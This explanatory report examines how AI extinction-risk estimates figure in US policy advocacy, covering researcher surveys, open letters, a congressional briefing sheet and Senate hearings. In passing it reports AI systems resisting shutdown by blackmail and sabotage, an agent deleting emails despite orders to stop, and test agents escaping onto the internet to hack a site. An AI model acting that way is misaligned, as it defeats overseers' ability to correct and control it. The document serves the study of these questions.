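# The use of AI catastrophe probabilities in policy advocacy and legislative debate

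## The risk figures lawmakers hear, and ways to judge their effect

Researchers and the heads of AI companies have published estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Campaigners and lawmakers quote these estimates to argue for regulation, and opponents dispute them. Whether quoting them has helped the case for regulation depends on what each number measures and on what counts as help.

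On 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont held a livestreamed panel on AI at the US Capitol, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). He asked whether people like Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, were exaggerating when they gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied that they were "sugarcoating it" and that the risk was probably "a lot higher than 20%". David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, believed it was above 50 percent. Sanders responded, "That is very comforting," according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

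The three figures measure different things, though a listener could easily take them for estimates of the same probability. Sanders had asked about the end of humanity, but Tegmark answered about the end of "civilization as we know it", and only if development goes ahead "completely unregulated". Krueger's figure was also conditional, applying "if we don't do anything".

### What a risk figure is

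A *risk figure* is a published number for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *P(doom)* is informal shorthand for one person's risk figure, and people often give theirs without defining "doom" or stating a time frame. Lawmakers use the term too. Senator Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum in December 2023 by asking participants for their P(doom), according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023).

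"Doom" has no settled meaning. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. The New York City Council heard two of these meanings at one hearing in October 2026. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, puts the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the council it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs". He said this could end in extinction but gave no probability for that outcome. Gioino (2026), in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how big the risk is.

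Time frames matter just as much. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, put the odds of extinction within a decade at over 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The best-known survey average covers a century. If the risk were 10 percent in every decade, the chance of surviving ten decades would be 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, which leaves a 65 percent risk over the century. Conversely, a constant risk that adds up to 14.4 percent over a century is about 1.5 percent a decade. Hardly anyone thinks the risk is constant, and somebody who expects very powerful AI soon would put most of it early. Even so, a lawmaker who hears "10 percent" from one witness and "14 percent" from another may suppose that the second is more alarmed, when the opposite may be true.

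*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that estimates depend heavily on how the forecaster expects AI development to go, how hard they expect alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) to be, and how they expect institutions to respond. A forecaster who expects strong regulation may therefore give a low number, which an opponent of regulation can cite as a reason not to regulate.

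One person's judgement differs from a survey result, which itself depends on who answers. Organizers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question that AI researchers had answered in 2023. The audience's average answer was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent for the researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap largely to who chose to attend, along with small changes to the question and the two years between the surveys.

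### The 2023 researcher survey

Most survey numbers in the political debate come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reported the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the survey in the autumn of 2023. It wrote to around 20,000 people, and 15 percent took part.

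The often quoted median of 5 percent and mean of 14.4 percent come from a question about how likely progress in AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" within the coming century. Only 655 people answered this question because the organizers assigned each respondent at random to one of three versions, as Katja Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Nearly everyone also answered a more general question, for which they had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then divide 100 percent among possible long-run outcomes. The table gives the four wordings in shortened form.

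| Event in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, once machines outperform people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
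| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Researchers asked the narrower question in the third row gave higher probabilities than those asked the broader question in the second. Losing control of AI is one of several ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Naming a particular route seems to have made extinction look more likely, and Grace and colleagues warn that framing can greatly influence responses.

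A lopsided set of answers can easily produce a mean almost three times the median. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 15, 25 and 80 percent. The median, the midpoint between the fifth and sixth answers, is 5 percent, and the mean is 14.4 percent. Without the answer of 80 percent, the median stays at 5 percent, but the mean drops to about 7 percent. Probabilities cannot go below zero, so no low answer can offset a very high one.

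An advocate can truthfully cite either the median or the mean. An advocate citing the median can say that "half of the researchers put the risk at 5 percent or more". This claim is modest and hard to attack, although an opponent can just as fairly reply that half put it at 5 percent or less. An advocate citing the mean can say that "on average, researchers put the risk at about one in seven", which is accurate but sounds much worse. It is misleading if the audience takes it as the view of a typical researcher, since seven of the imaginary ten gave an answer below the mean.

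Advocates also quote a third statistic, the share of researchers who put the risk at or above some threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal to halt the race toward AI far beyond human ability, cites the 38 percent who gave at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome. At the Sanders panel, Krueger went further and said multiple surveys show that "most" AI experts see at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something equally bad. In the 2023 survey, most respondents gave a chance that high on only one wording of the question, the one about human inability to control AI.

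Risk figures often lose detail when they are repeated. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports the 14.4 percent as a mean "extinction risk", but respondents could also have had disempowerment in mind. A world in which people survive but permanently lose any say over their future would count toward the 14.4 percent, and nobody can tell from the answers how much of the figure it accounts for.

Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI with no known skill at forecasting. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main scientific association, declined to take part because he thought the questions were slanted. AI Impacts has a good answer to the suspicion that worried researchers were more likely to respond and so pushed the result up. The median was also 5 percent among respondents who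 had given little or no thought to the social effects of such machines.

Other expert surveys produce percentages that resemble risk figures but measure agreement among experts, not the likelihood of a catastrophe. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with a series of statements. About 77 percent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated.

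### Hinton's and Amodei's numbers

Sanders read out Hinton's figure, a "10 to 20% chance for AI to wipe us out". It has the plainest meaning of the numbers in regular political use because it refers to extinction, but it is usually quoted without a time frame, and Sanders gave none. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", Axios reported. Krueger told the Sanders panel that Hinton's own estimate is closer to 50 percent and that Hinton lowers it out of regard for what other experts think. If so, the 10 to 20 percent figure already partly reflects other experts' opinions, and an advocate who cites both Hinton and a survey of researchers is to some extent counting the same opinions twice.

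At a conference in Washington on 17 September 2025, Jim VandeHei of Axios asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for his p(doom). Axios explains the term as the probability that AI goes wrong, and specifically that it destroys humanity. Amodei said "I really hate that term", then gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). His quoted words do not define "badly", and the account gives no time frame. The two chances add up to 100 percent and leave no room for a middling outcome, which suggests he was speaking loosely more than giving a worked-out forecast.

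*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Amodei's earlier estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". His quoted words don't mention extinction in either that estimate or his 2025 one, although the question he was asked in 2025 was, by Axios' definition, about the destruction of humanity. A speaker who says that the head of Anthropic sees a one in four chance of human extinction is relying more on that question than on his answer.

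### Four kinds of evidence

Lawmakers usually hear risk figures alongside other evidence. The Sanders panel and its host, for example, brought up four kinds of evidence in about 75 minutes, one of which was Hinton's figure.

Sanders also read out an *extinction statement*, a public warning, with no probability attached, that AI could cause human extinction. In the best-known one, from 2023, hundreds of researchers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Because the statement gave no number, people who would never have agreed on one could all sign it, but readers could not tell whether the signatories meant one chance in a thousand or one in two.

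Tegmark described a *demonstrated capability*, meaning something dangerous that testers or users have seen a model do. In an experiment, an AI system learned that it would be shut down at 5 p.m., found emails showing that the executive responsible was having an affair, and threatened to expose him unless he called off the shutdown. Unlike a forecast, an experiment like this can be repeated by other researchers, though sceptics can object that the experimenters set up the situation.

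Krueger described an *incident*, an event outside planned testing in which an AI system caused harm or acted without authorization. A researcher at Meta had asked an AI agent to tidy an inbox, and it began deleting all the emails and continued despite repeated orders to stop. The event was real, but losing emails is far less serious than a catastrophe.

Larger incidents narrow that distance. At the New York hearing, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo cited a case OpenAI had made public, in which its agents got onto the open internet during an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Gioino reports him saying that the agents had previously earned "reasonable-looking scores" on alignment tests, so Kokotajlo could also use the break-in as evidence against the tests. Members of the House of Representatives made a similar argument in a letter to Speaker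 Mike Johnson, which Rep. Casar's office published. They asked for hearings into the causes of recent incidents and possible negligence by the companies, and urged Congress to act before one led to "a much larger catastrophe".

### What would count as helping

A risk figure can draw attention without having any other effect. In a resignation post in September 2026, Coxon accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios reported that the post drew over 110 million views on X. Within days, growing numbers of US lawmakers were calling for new rules, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026).

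Beliefs about how likely or serious a catastrophe is and support for a policy are separate outcomes, so an advocate who persuades a lawmaker that the risk is 5 percent still has to make the case for a particular law. In the 2023 researcher survey, a majority saw at least a 5 percent chance of extinction or a similar outcome. When Grace and colleagues asked what pace of AI progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, 38 percent chose a faster pace than the current one and 35 percent a slower one.

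The last outcome is *votes or the text of a law*. The New York council held its hearing to weigh a package of AI bills, so testimony there was much closer to a vote than it has been in Congress. Three years after the extinction statement, Sanders told the panel that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat.

Researchers can study these four outcomes in several ways, but no single method covers them all. Transcripts, letters and bills show who quoted which figure to whom and what text resulted, but they rarely show that the figure changed anyone's mind. The New York council members heard Coxon's "more likely than not" and Kokotajlo's account of the Hugging Face break-in at the same hearing, so the record will not show how much each influenced their votes.

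An experiment can isolate the effect of a risk figure by randomly assigning people to see it or not. If the groups are large enough, a clear difference in their beliefs or their support for a policy can be attributed to the figure. But participants are seldom legislators, and they usually read a short text once and answer soon afterwards, with no lobbyist or party leader to contradict it. Questioning one audience before and after an event, as at Harvard, is closer to real persuasion, but on its own it cannot show which part of the event changed people's minds.

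Polls can track the wider public's views for months, but they can't easily separate the effect of risk warnings from other influences. Axios noted that Americans were already souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centers when the extinction warnings of September 2026 arrived. Wording also matters as much as it does in surveys of researchers. Sanders cited polling in which 95 percent of Americans opposed an uncontrolled race to superintelligence. Few people would favor a race described as uncontrolled, so the result is of little use to a senator deciding how to vote on a particular bill.

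## Open letters and campaign material

The five best-known public letters on AI risk, published between March 2023 and July 2026, give no figure for that risk. Their organizers relied on the signatures for authority. Campaigners do include figures in the material they write for congressional offices, but these can differ considerably from the figures in the original sources.

### Five letters

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, organized the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm from AI. The signatories included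 Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names when the letter was released, and the Future of Life Institute has since listed 31,810.

The starkest line in the pause letter is the question "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The letter does not use the word "extinction" or give a probability. The signatories proposed that labs and outside experts write safety protocols that make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Under that standard of proof, critics would not need to estimate the risk, because developers would have to rule it out.

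The Future of Life Institute's staff made a similar argument when people accused them of feeding hype. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), they conceded that they might be wrong to think human-level AI is possible and fairly near, but "if we are not, the implications for our society are profound". This gives lawmakers a reason to investigate, but it is little help in ranking AI against other dangers, because that requires some idea of the odds.

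Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single 22-word sentence that puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposes no policy. More than 350 people had signed it by the day of its release, including three chief executives of leading AI companies. Ted Lieu, a sitting member of Congress, also signed. No leader of Meta had signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

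Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, came closest of any organizer to explaining why the statement gave no probability, though he was discussing its lack of policy proposals and did not mention probabilities. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that he wanted a text short enough to unite experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies. He said the center had decided against "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because such a list "dilutes the message". The announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction* (2023), gave another aim, to bring the subject "further into the overton window", meaning the range of views that people can voice without losing standing. Having many eminent signatories can achieve this without a probability estimate.

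The next letter came from inside the companies. In June 2024, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, addressed AI companies and not governments. They made four requests:

- no agreements that forbid criticism of a company over risk;
- an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent organization;
- freedom for employees to raise concerns openly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
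- no retaliation against employees who go public after other channels fail.

TIME reported that 11 of the 13 signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names. They described risks ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". Their requests make sense whether the chance of extinction is 1 percent or 50 percent. They also complained that companies hold non-public information about "the risk levels of different kinds of harm", which, if true, is a reason to distrust any outsider's figure.

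In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute followed with a much stronger demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the supporters. The Center for AI Safety soon reported over 50,000 signatures. The introductory note, which is separate from the sentence that people signed, lists "potential human extinction" last among its concerns.

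The many percentages in the publicity for the 2025 statement measured public opinion. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a republished press release, cites a poll in which 64 percent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The 2023 press release also cited a poll, in which 61 percent of Americans believed AI threatens humanity's future. On the risk itself, the 2025 release only quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who gave no percentage but said that the technology, "according to its developers, has a significant chance to cause human extinction".

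Employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems do themselves. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories, and calls the wording "notably careful and slightly vague". *AI's manifesto war* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters his company's researchers had helped shape the letter. Roughly 1,400 people had signed by September, according to *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects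 it* (The Next Web, 2026).

The letter describes the danger as "a real risk" that AI capabilities accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Like the pause letter, it does not mention extinction.

### What a number would have cost

The signatories of the July letter could agree on a request for better tools, but the comments some of them attached suggest that it would have been hard to agree on a risk figure. A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 names and 70 comments from the day of publication, and none of the comments contains such a figure. A data scientist at Meta thought the most likely outcomes were good. An employee of Anthropic called building smarter-than-human machines without knowing how to control them "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". An anonymous signatory at Google wanted more time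 for understanding "even if the risk is very low".

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the letter's vagueness was deliberate and right. People could sign "without having to endorse a particular view of the risks we face", and he thinks a more explicit text would have attracted fewer and less important names. He also quotes a critic of the vagueness, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research and advocacy group. The letter opens by saying that AI could create a much better future but "that outcome is not guaranteed". Soares read this as a soft way of admitting that experts cannot agree whether the chance of destroying civilization is 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent. He argued that if engineers disagreed in that way about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once.

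Soares has a point about candor, because a reader of the July letter cannot tell that some of its signatories fear AI could kill everyone, and a lawmaker could take "emerging risks" to mean more break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. But given his two ranges, an honest joint figure would have to run from 2 percent to more than 90, and an opponent could cite so wide a range as proof that nobody knows the probability.

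Signatories can still give their own probability estimates. Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon both signed in July and gave theirs in September and October. The letter therefore shows how many insiders are worried, and each person is responsible for their own estimate.

A signature count is limited as evidence because it doesn't show how many people saw the text and declined to sign. Mowshowitz reproduces a rough calculation, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that the signatories made up 9.8 percent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google's AI operation. Many of the others may have agreed without signing, or never heard of the letter. An advocate can fairly say that more than a thousand employees signed, including several of the most senior, but not that AI company employees as a whole hold the view.

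Among the five letters, those signed by heads of the leading companies made modest policy requests or none. The pause letter called for a demanding policy and, as Roose noted, drew few signatures from the leading labs. Three of their chief executives signed the 2023 extinction statement, which proposed no policy. One chief executive and many senior researchers signed the 2026 letter, which made a modest request in mild language. Timing may explain some of this, since the technology and the politics had changed a great deal by 2026.

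### A briefing sheet for Congress

*AI Safety Briefing* (Torres, 2026), a four-page briefing sheet from April 2026, urges Congress to act and gives a probability near the top. The second sentence of its summary reads "Anthropic's CEO estimates a 10-25% chance of civilizational catastrophe." The estimate appears again lower on the first page, under a heading about the people who build these systems "sounding the alarm". A briefing sheet can open with a number like this because it has one author and doesn't need a coalition's agreement. The opening is striking because the CEO, Dario Amodei, has an obvious commercial reason to play down the danger.

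On the fourth page, Torres attributes the 10 to 25 percent estimate to "the CEOs building these systems", though the first page attributes it to only one company head. The sheet quotes other company heads, but without percentages. Altman describes the bad case as "lights out for all of us", and Sundar Pichai of Google calls the underlying risk "actually pretty high". Neither remark supports 10 to 25 percent as a figure for CEOs in general, and a hostile staffer could easily spot the discrepancy by comparing the two pages.

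Torres puts "civilizational catastrophe" in quotation marks, although it appears to paraphrase Amodei's longer phrase about something going "catastrophically wrong". He gives no time frame, and he prints the extinction statement directly below the summary, so a hurried reader could easily mistake Amodei's percentage for a probability of extinction. The sheet also uses Amodei's older range, although he had given a figure of 25 percent seven months before.

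Torres supports the case with other evidence besides the risk figure. Two of the four pages cover the growing abilities of AI systems and their misbehavior, including an OpenAI model that sabotaged its own shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 tests. Another part reports poll results, including 97 percent support for safety rules. Within a few minutes, a congressional aide sees a personal guess, a test result and a share of the public, all expressed as percentages. The guess has the weakest basis of the three but is displayed most prominently.

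Torres ends by asking for a ban on superintelligence until scientists prove it safe, an international treaty, and action by the Defense and Homeland Security departments under their existing powers. He refers offices that want a policy briefing to ControlAI, a group that has also campaigned among British parliamentarians. Amodei's figure supports the claim that the matter is urgent, but not the claim that defense agencies are the right ones to act. Torres argues for that separately, on the grounds that they can move fast and have no mandate to promote the industry.

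### "Half of AI researchers"

According to a popular slogan, half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction. The slogan comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the forerunner of the 2023 researcher survey. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2021. It received 738 responses, some partial, for a response rate of 17 percent.

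Three of the survey's questions are relevant to the slogan. The last column shows the share of respondents who answered 10 percent or more, as far as it can be determined from the published results.

| Event in the 2022 question | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, "e.g. human extinction", once machines outperform people at every task | 5% | 48% |
| AI advances cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% | At most half |
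| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | At least half |

The middle row, on extinction from AI by any route, is closest to the slogan but gives it the least support. Its median was 5 percent, so a majority cannot have answered 10 percent or more. The slogan fits the bottom row, where the median was 10 percent. It nearly fits the top row too, and the surveyors wrote in AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* that "nearly half of people are at ten percent or more". That wording is close to "half of AI researchers", but the question asked about an "extremely bad" outcome, and extinction was only an example.

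AI Impacts gave each of the two lower questions to a random subset of respondents. In the published data, 149 people answered the general question and 162 answered the one about control. So the best support for the claim about "half of AI researchers" comes from 162 people, who were 22 percent of respondents and under 4 percent of the people AI Impacts contacted.

Most respondents never saw the question, so the small number of answers does not show that most of them skipped it, as critics sometimes claim. For a share near one half, a random sample of 162 has a 95% margin of error of only about 8 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.25/162)). The result also held up in the much larger 2023 survey, where the control question had the same median.

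That margin covers only the random variation in who received which question. It does not account for the 83 percent of researchers who did not respond, whose views might differ. A 17 percent response rate is not unusual for such a survey. AI Impacts defended the 2023 survey's similar rate by citing an analysis of 199 surveys, which had a median response rate of 26 percent and tended to have lower rates when sent to more people. But an ordinary response rate does not make the respondents typical, and the phrase "half of AI researchers" extends the result to people who did not answer.

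Results for the survey's control question support both of the slogan's figures, the 10 percent threshold and the share of one half. But the slogan omits the phrase about disempowerment, so every answer appears to be about extinction. It also omits the cause named in the question, human inability to control AI. This matters because respondents who saw the broader question without that cause gave a median half as high. Nor does the slogan show how widely opinions varied. For the "extremely bad" outcome, 25 percent of respondents gave a probability of zero.

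An advocate could make the claim accurate and keep nearly all of its force by writing, "In a 2022 survey, at least half of the 162 AI researchers asked gave a 10 percent or higher chance that failure to control AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe."

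## Testimony and lawmakers' statements in the US Congress

Since 2023, members of Congress have heard repeated warnings that AI could cause human extinction, but most included no probability. The clearest example of a probability appearing in a bill is Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent, which Senator Sanders quoted in a March 2026 proposal to halt construction of AI data centers. A Senate leader once asked a roomful of experts for their p(doom) at a closed meeting.

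### The Senate Judiciary hearings

Sam Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement appeared with his signature. The chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, began by playing a clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Blumenthal said his "biggest nightmare" was the loss of huge numbers of jobs, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, wondered whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb, and said nobody in the room knew. None of the three senators who made opening statements mentioned extinction or gave a probability.

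Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana hypothesized that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology "to kill all of us", according to HealthExec's *Heard on Capitol Hill*. He called the existence of such a group "likely" but did not say how likely the group was to succeed.

The most ambitious proposal at the May hearing, whose chair was worried mainly about jobs, was a new federal agency for AI. Altman discussed how such an agency could license AI programs, and senators from both parties supported creating one, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Altman later reversed himself, telling senators at his first major hearing of President Trump's second term that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Mowshowitz guesses that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with a changed mood.

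Blumenthal used much starker language when the subcommittee met again on 25 July 2023 to hear Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. He told them that they had given "objective, fact-based views" of the dangers, including "potentially even human extinction". The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024), shows that within a few minutes he connected this warning to proposals for licensing high-risk AI development, testing by independent parties, and an agency that would also research countermeasures. But he had already called for testing, disclosure of known risks and liability in May, so the warning about extinction cannot explain everything he proposed.

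Amodei divided the risks into short-term, medium-term and long-term ones, and put the threat to humanity from autonomous AI in the long-term group. He spoke mainly about the medium term. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months to see whether AI could help people make biological weapons. Amodei said the models of that time could supply some of the missing knowledge, and he saw a substantial risk that models two or three years later could supply all of it. He did not give a probability. He also urged the senators to fund better ways of measuring AI risks, because without them any regulation would be a rubber stamp.

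Bengio calculated that the right regulation and liability rules could make the appearance of a rogue AI perhaps 100 times less likely, but he did not say how likely it was to begin with. Senators could conclude from his answer that regulation would work well, but not how much risk it would remove. If the initial chance were 10 percent, a hundredfold cut would remove 9.9 percentage points of risk. If it were 1 in 10,000, the same cut would remove only about 0.01 percentage points.

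Russell described the use of probability as a safety requirement. He recalled that nuclear regulators had once required designers to show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years. The requirement later rose to a million years, and then to ten million. He credited the improvement to a real scientific understanding of materials and designs, which AI developers do not yet have for their own systems. A limit like this is a rule that a company must meet, whereas Hinton's 10 to 20 percent is one person's judgement of what will happen.

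Russell estimated the cash value of human-level AI at no less than $14 quadrillion, but for the danger he relied on Alan Turing's 1951 warning that people should expect the machines to take control.

Sen. Richard Blumenthal doubted that a pause would happen and compared the industry to a gold rush, while Sen. Josh Hawley said the "true nightmare" was a few corporations becoming governments unto themselves. Hawley listed his priorities as workers, children, consumers and national security. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Hawley's office, highlights his questions about large technology companies, supply chains and jobs moving abroad.

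On 17 September 2024 the subcommittee heard from four former insiders: Helen Toner, who had sat on OpenAI's board; William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the right-to-warn letter that June; Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google; and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta. Toner warned that AI at least as capable as people could, at worst, lead to human extinction. Saunders thought companies might build human-level AI in as little as three years. Toner's proposals included transparency rules, outside audits and protection for whistleblowers.

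Toner testified again on 22 April 2026, at a Judiciary Committee hearing on Chinese theft of American innovation. Her employer, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, summarized her testimony as covering security and competition with China, with particular attention to Chinese firms' copying of American models (CSET, 2026). A week later, Sanders quoted her as having just told the Senate that AI companies are "deadly serious" about building machines that outperform humans at everything. He was probably quoting from that hearing.

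### Schumer's question

In the autumn of 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" for senators and invited experts. The eighth, on 6 December, was about long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios".

Schumer began by asking every participant for their p(doom), people in the room told Axios. Some declined to answer, and the others' answers were "all over the place". One participant called the episode "kind of surreal". Schumer confirmed to Axios that the topic had come up but would not give his own figure. Axios did not report who answered or what numbers they gave.

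Schumer's prepared remarks, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (Schumer, 2023), do not include the p(doom) question. In them, he promised a discussion "in concrete and sober terms" and said the goal was "not to cause panic". The evidence that he asked the question is therefore the anonymous accounts and his own partial confirmation. Together they make it very likely that he asked it, but the exact wording is unknown. Axios explains p(doom) as the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can match people across nearly all kinds of intellectual work, would be disastrous for humanity. Participants who doubted that AGI would arrive at all could have given very low numbers for that reason alone.

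The senators had deliberately invited people with different views, which also made a wide spread of estimates likely. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Sen. Chuck Schumer's office, lists 15 participants besides Schumer. They included Bengio, Russell and Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as well as Andrew Ng, a prominent skeptic of extinction fears, and Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic and OpenAI each sent a senior figure, and Hodan Omaar came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank.

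Participants also filed written statements. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023), he warned of catastrophic risks "up to and including human extinction" and quoted the extinction statement, but gave no probability. He called further progress toward AGI, at the existing level of safety and understanding, "an unacceptable risk". His remedy was to make developers prove to regulators that a system is safe before they release it, as makers of aircraft and medicines must. Since "safe" was too vague for a legal requirement, he proposed starting with proof that a system would not do certain plainly unacceptable things:

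- copy itself or break into other computers;
- reveal classified information that matters to national security;
- defame real people.

Any system that crossed one of these lines would have to be taken off the market. Under this rule, as under the pause letter's demand for proof of safety, the regulator would not have to estimate the risk. But someone would still have to decide what counts as adequate proof, and Russell's example of nuclear power suggests that this may mean setting a tolerable failure rate. Zeng Yi, an AI researcher in Beijing, said at Sanders's 2026 panel that a mathematically guaranteed, 100 percent safe AI may be impossible.

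After the forum, Schumer told reporters that some participants were less alarmed about catastrophic risks than he had expected. The Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence* also reported him saying that the panelists had taken a calmer approach. Attendees told the newspaper that participants were clearly divided between those convinced of the threat from AGI and those who doubted it would come soon. Schumer's remarks are a rare public sign of how a lawmaker reacted after hearing such estimates, and they suggest he was more reassured than alarmed. But he was speaking after a two-hour discussion and did not say that the estimates had reassured him.

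Senator Todd Young of Indiana, one of the other organizers, objected to dividing risks into "doomsday level" and "not doomsday level". He saw "many gradations in between" and wanted a vocabulary and a method for measuring them. A p(doom) is poorly suited to that purpose because it gives only the chance of the worst outcome.

*Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (Schumer, 2023) lists four points on which Schumer thought everyone could agree. One was that alignment research is "key to decreasing existential risk" and that the federal government should help it happen quickly. Another was that Congress must create and enforce guardrails to prevent "a race to the bottom". Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota said the organizers were considering "five or six" bills, but he would not name them.

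### The 2024 Senate roadmap

The four organizers, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a policy roadmap in May 2024 that contains no risk figure. In the introduction, they listed "potential doomsday scenarios" among the concerns that brought them together. In his written statement, Russell called the December forum "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", while the senators listed it as "Safeguarding Against AI Risks".

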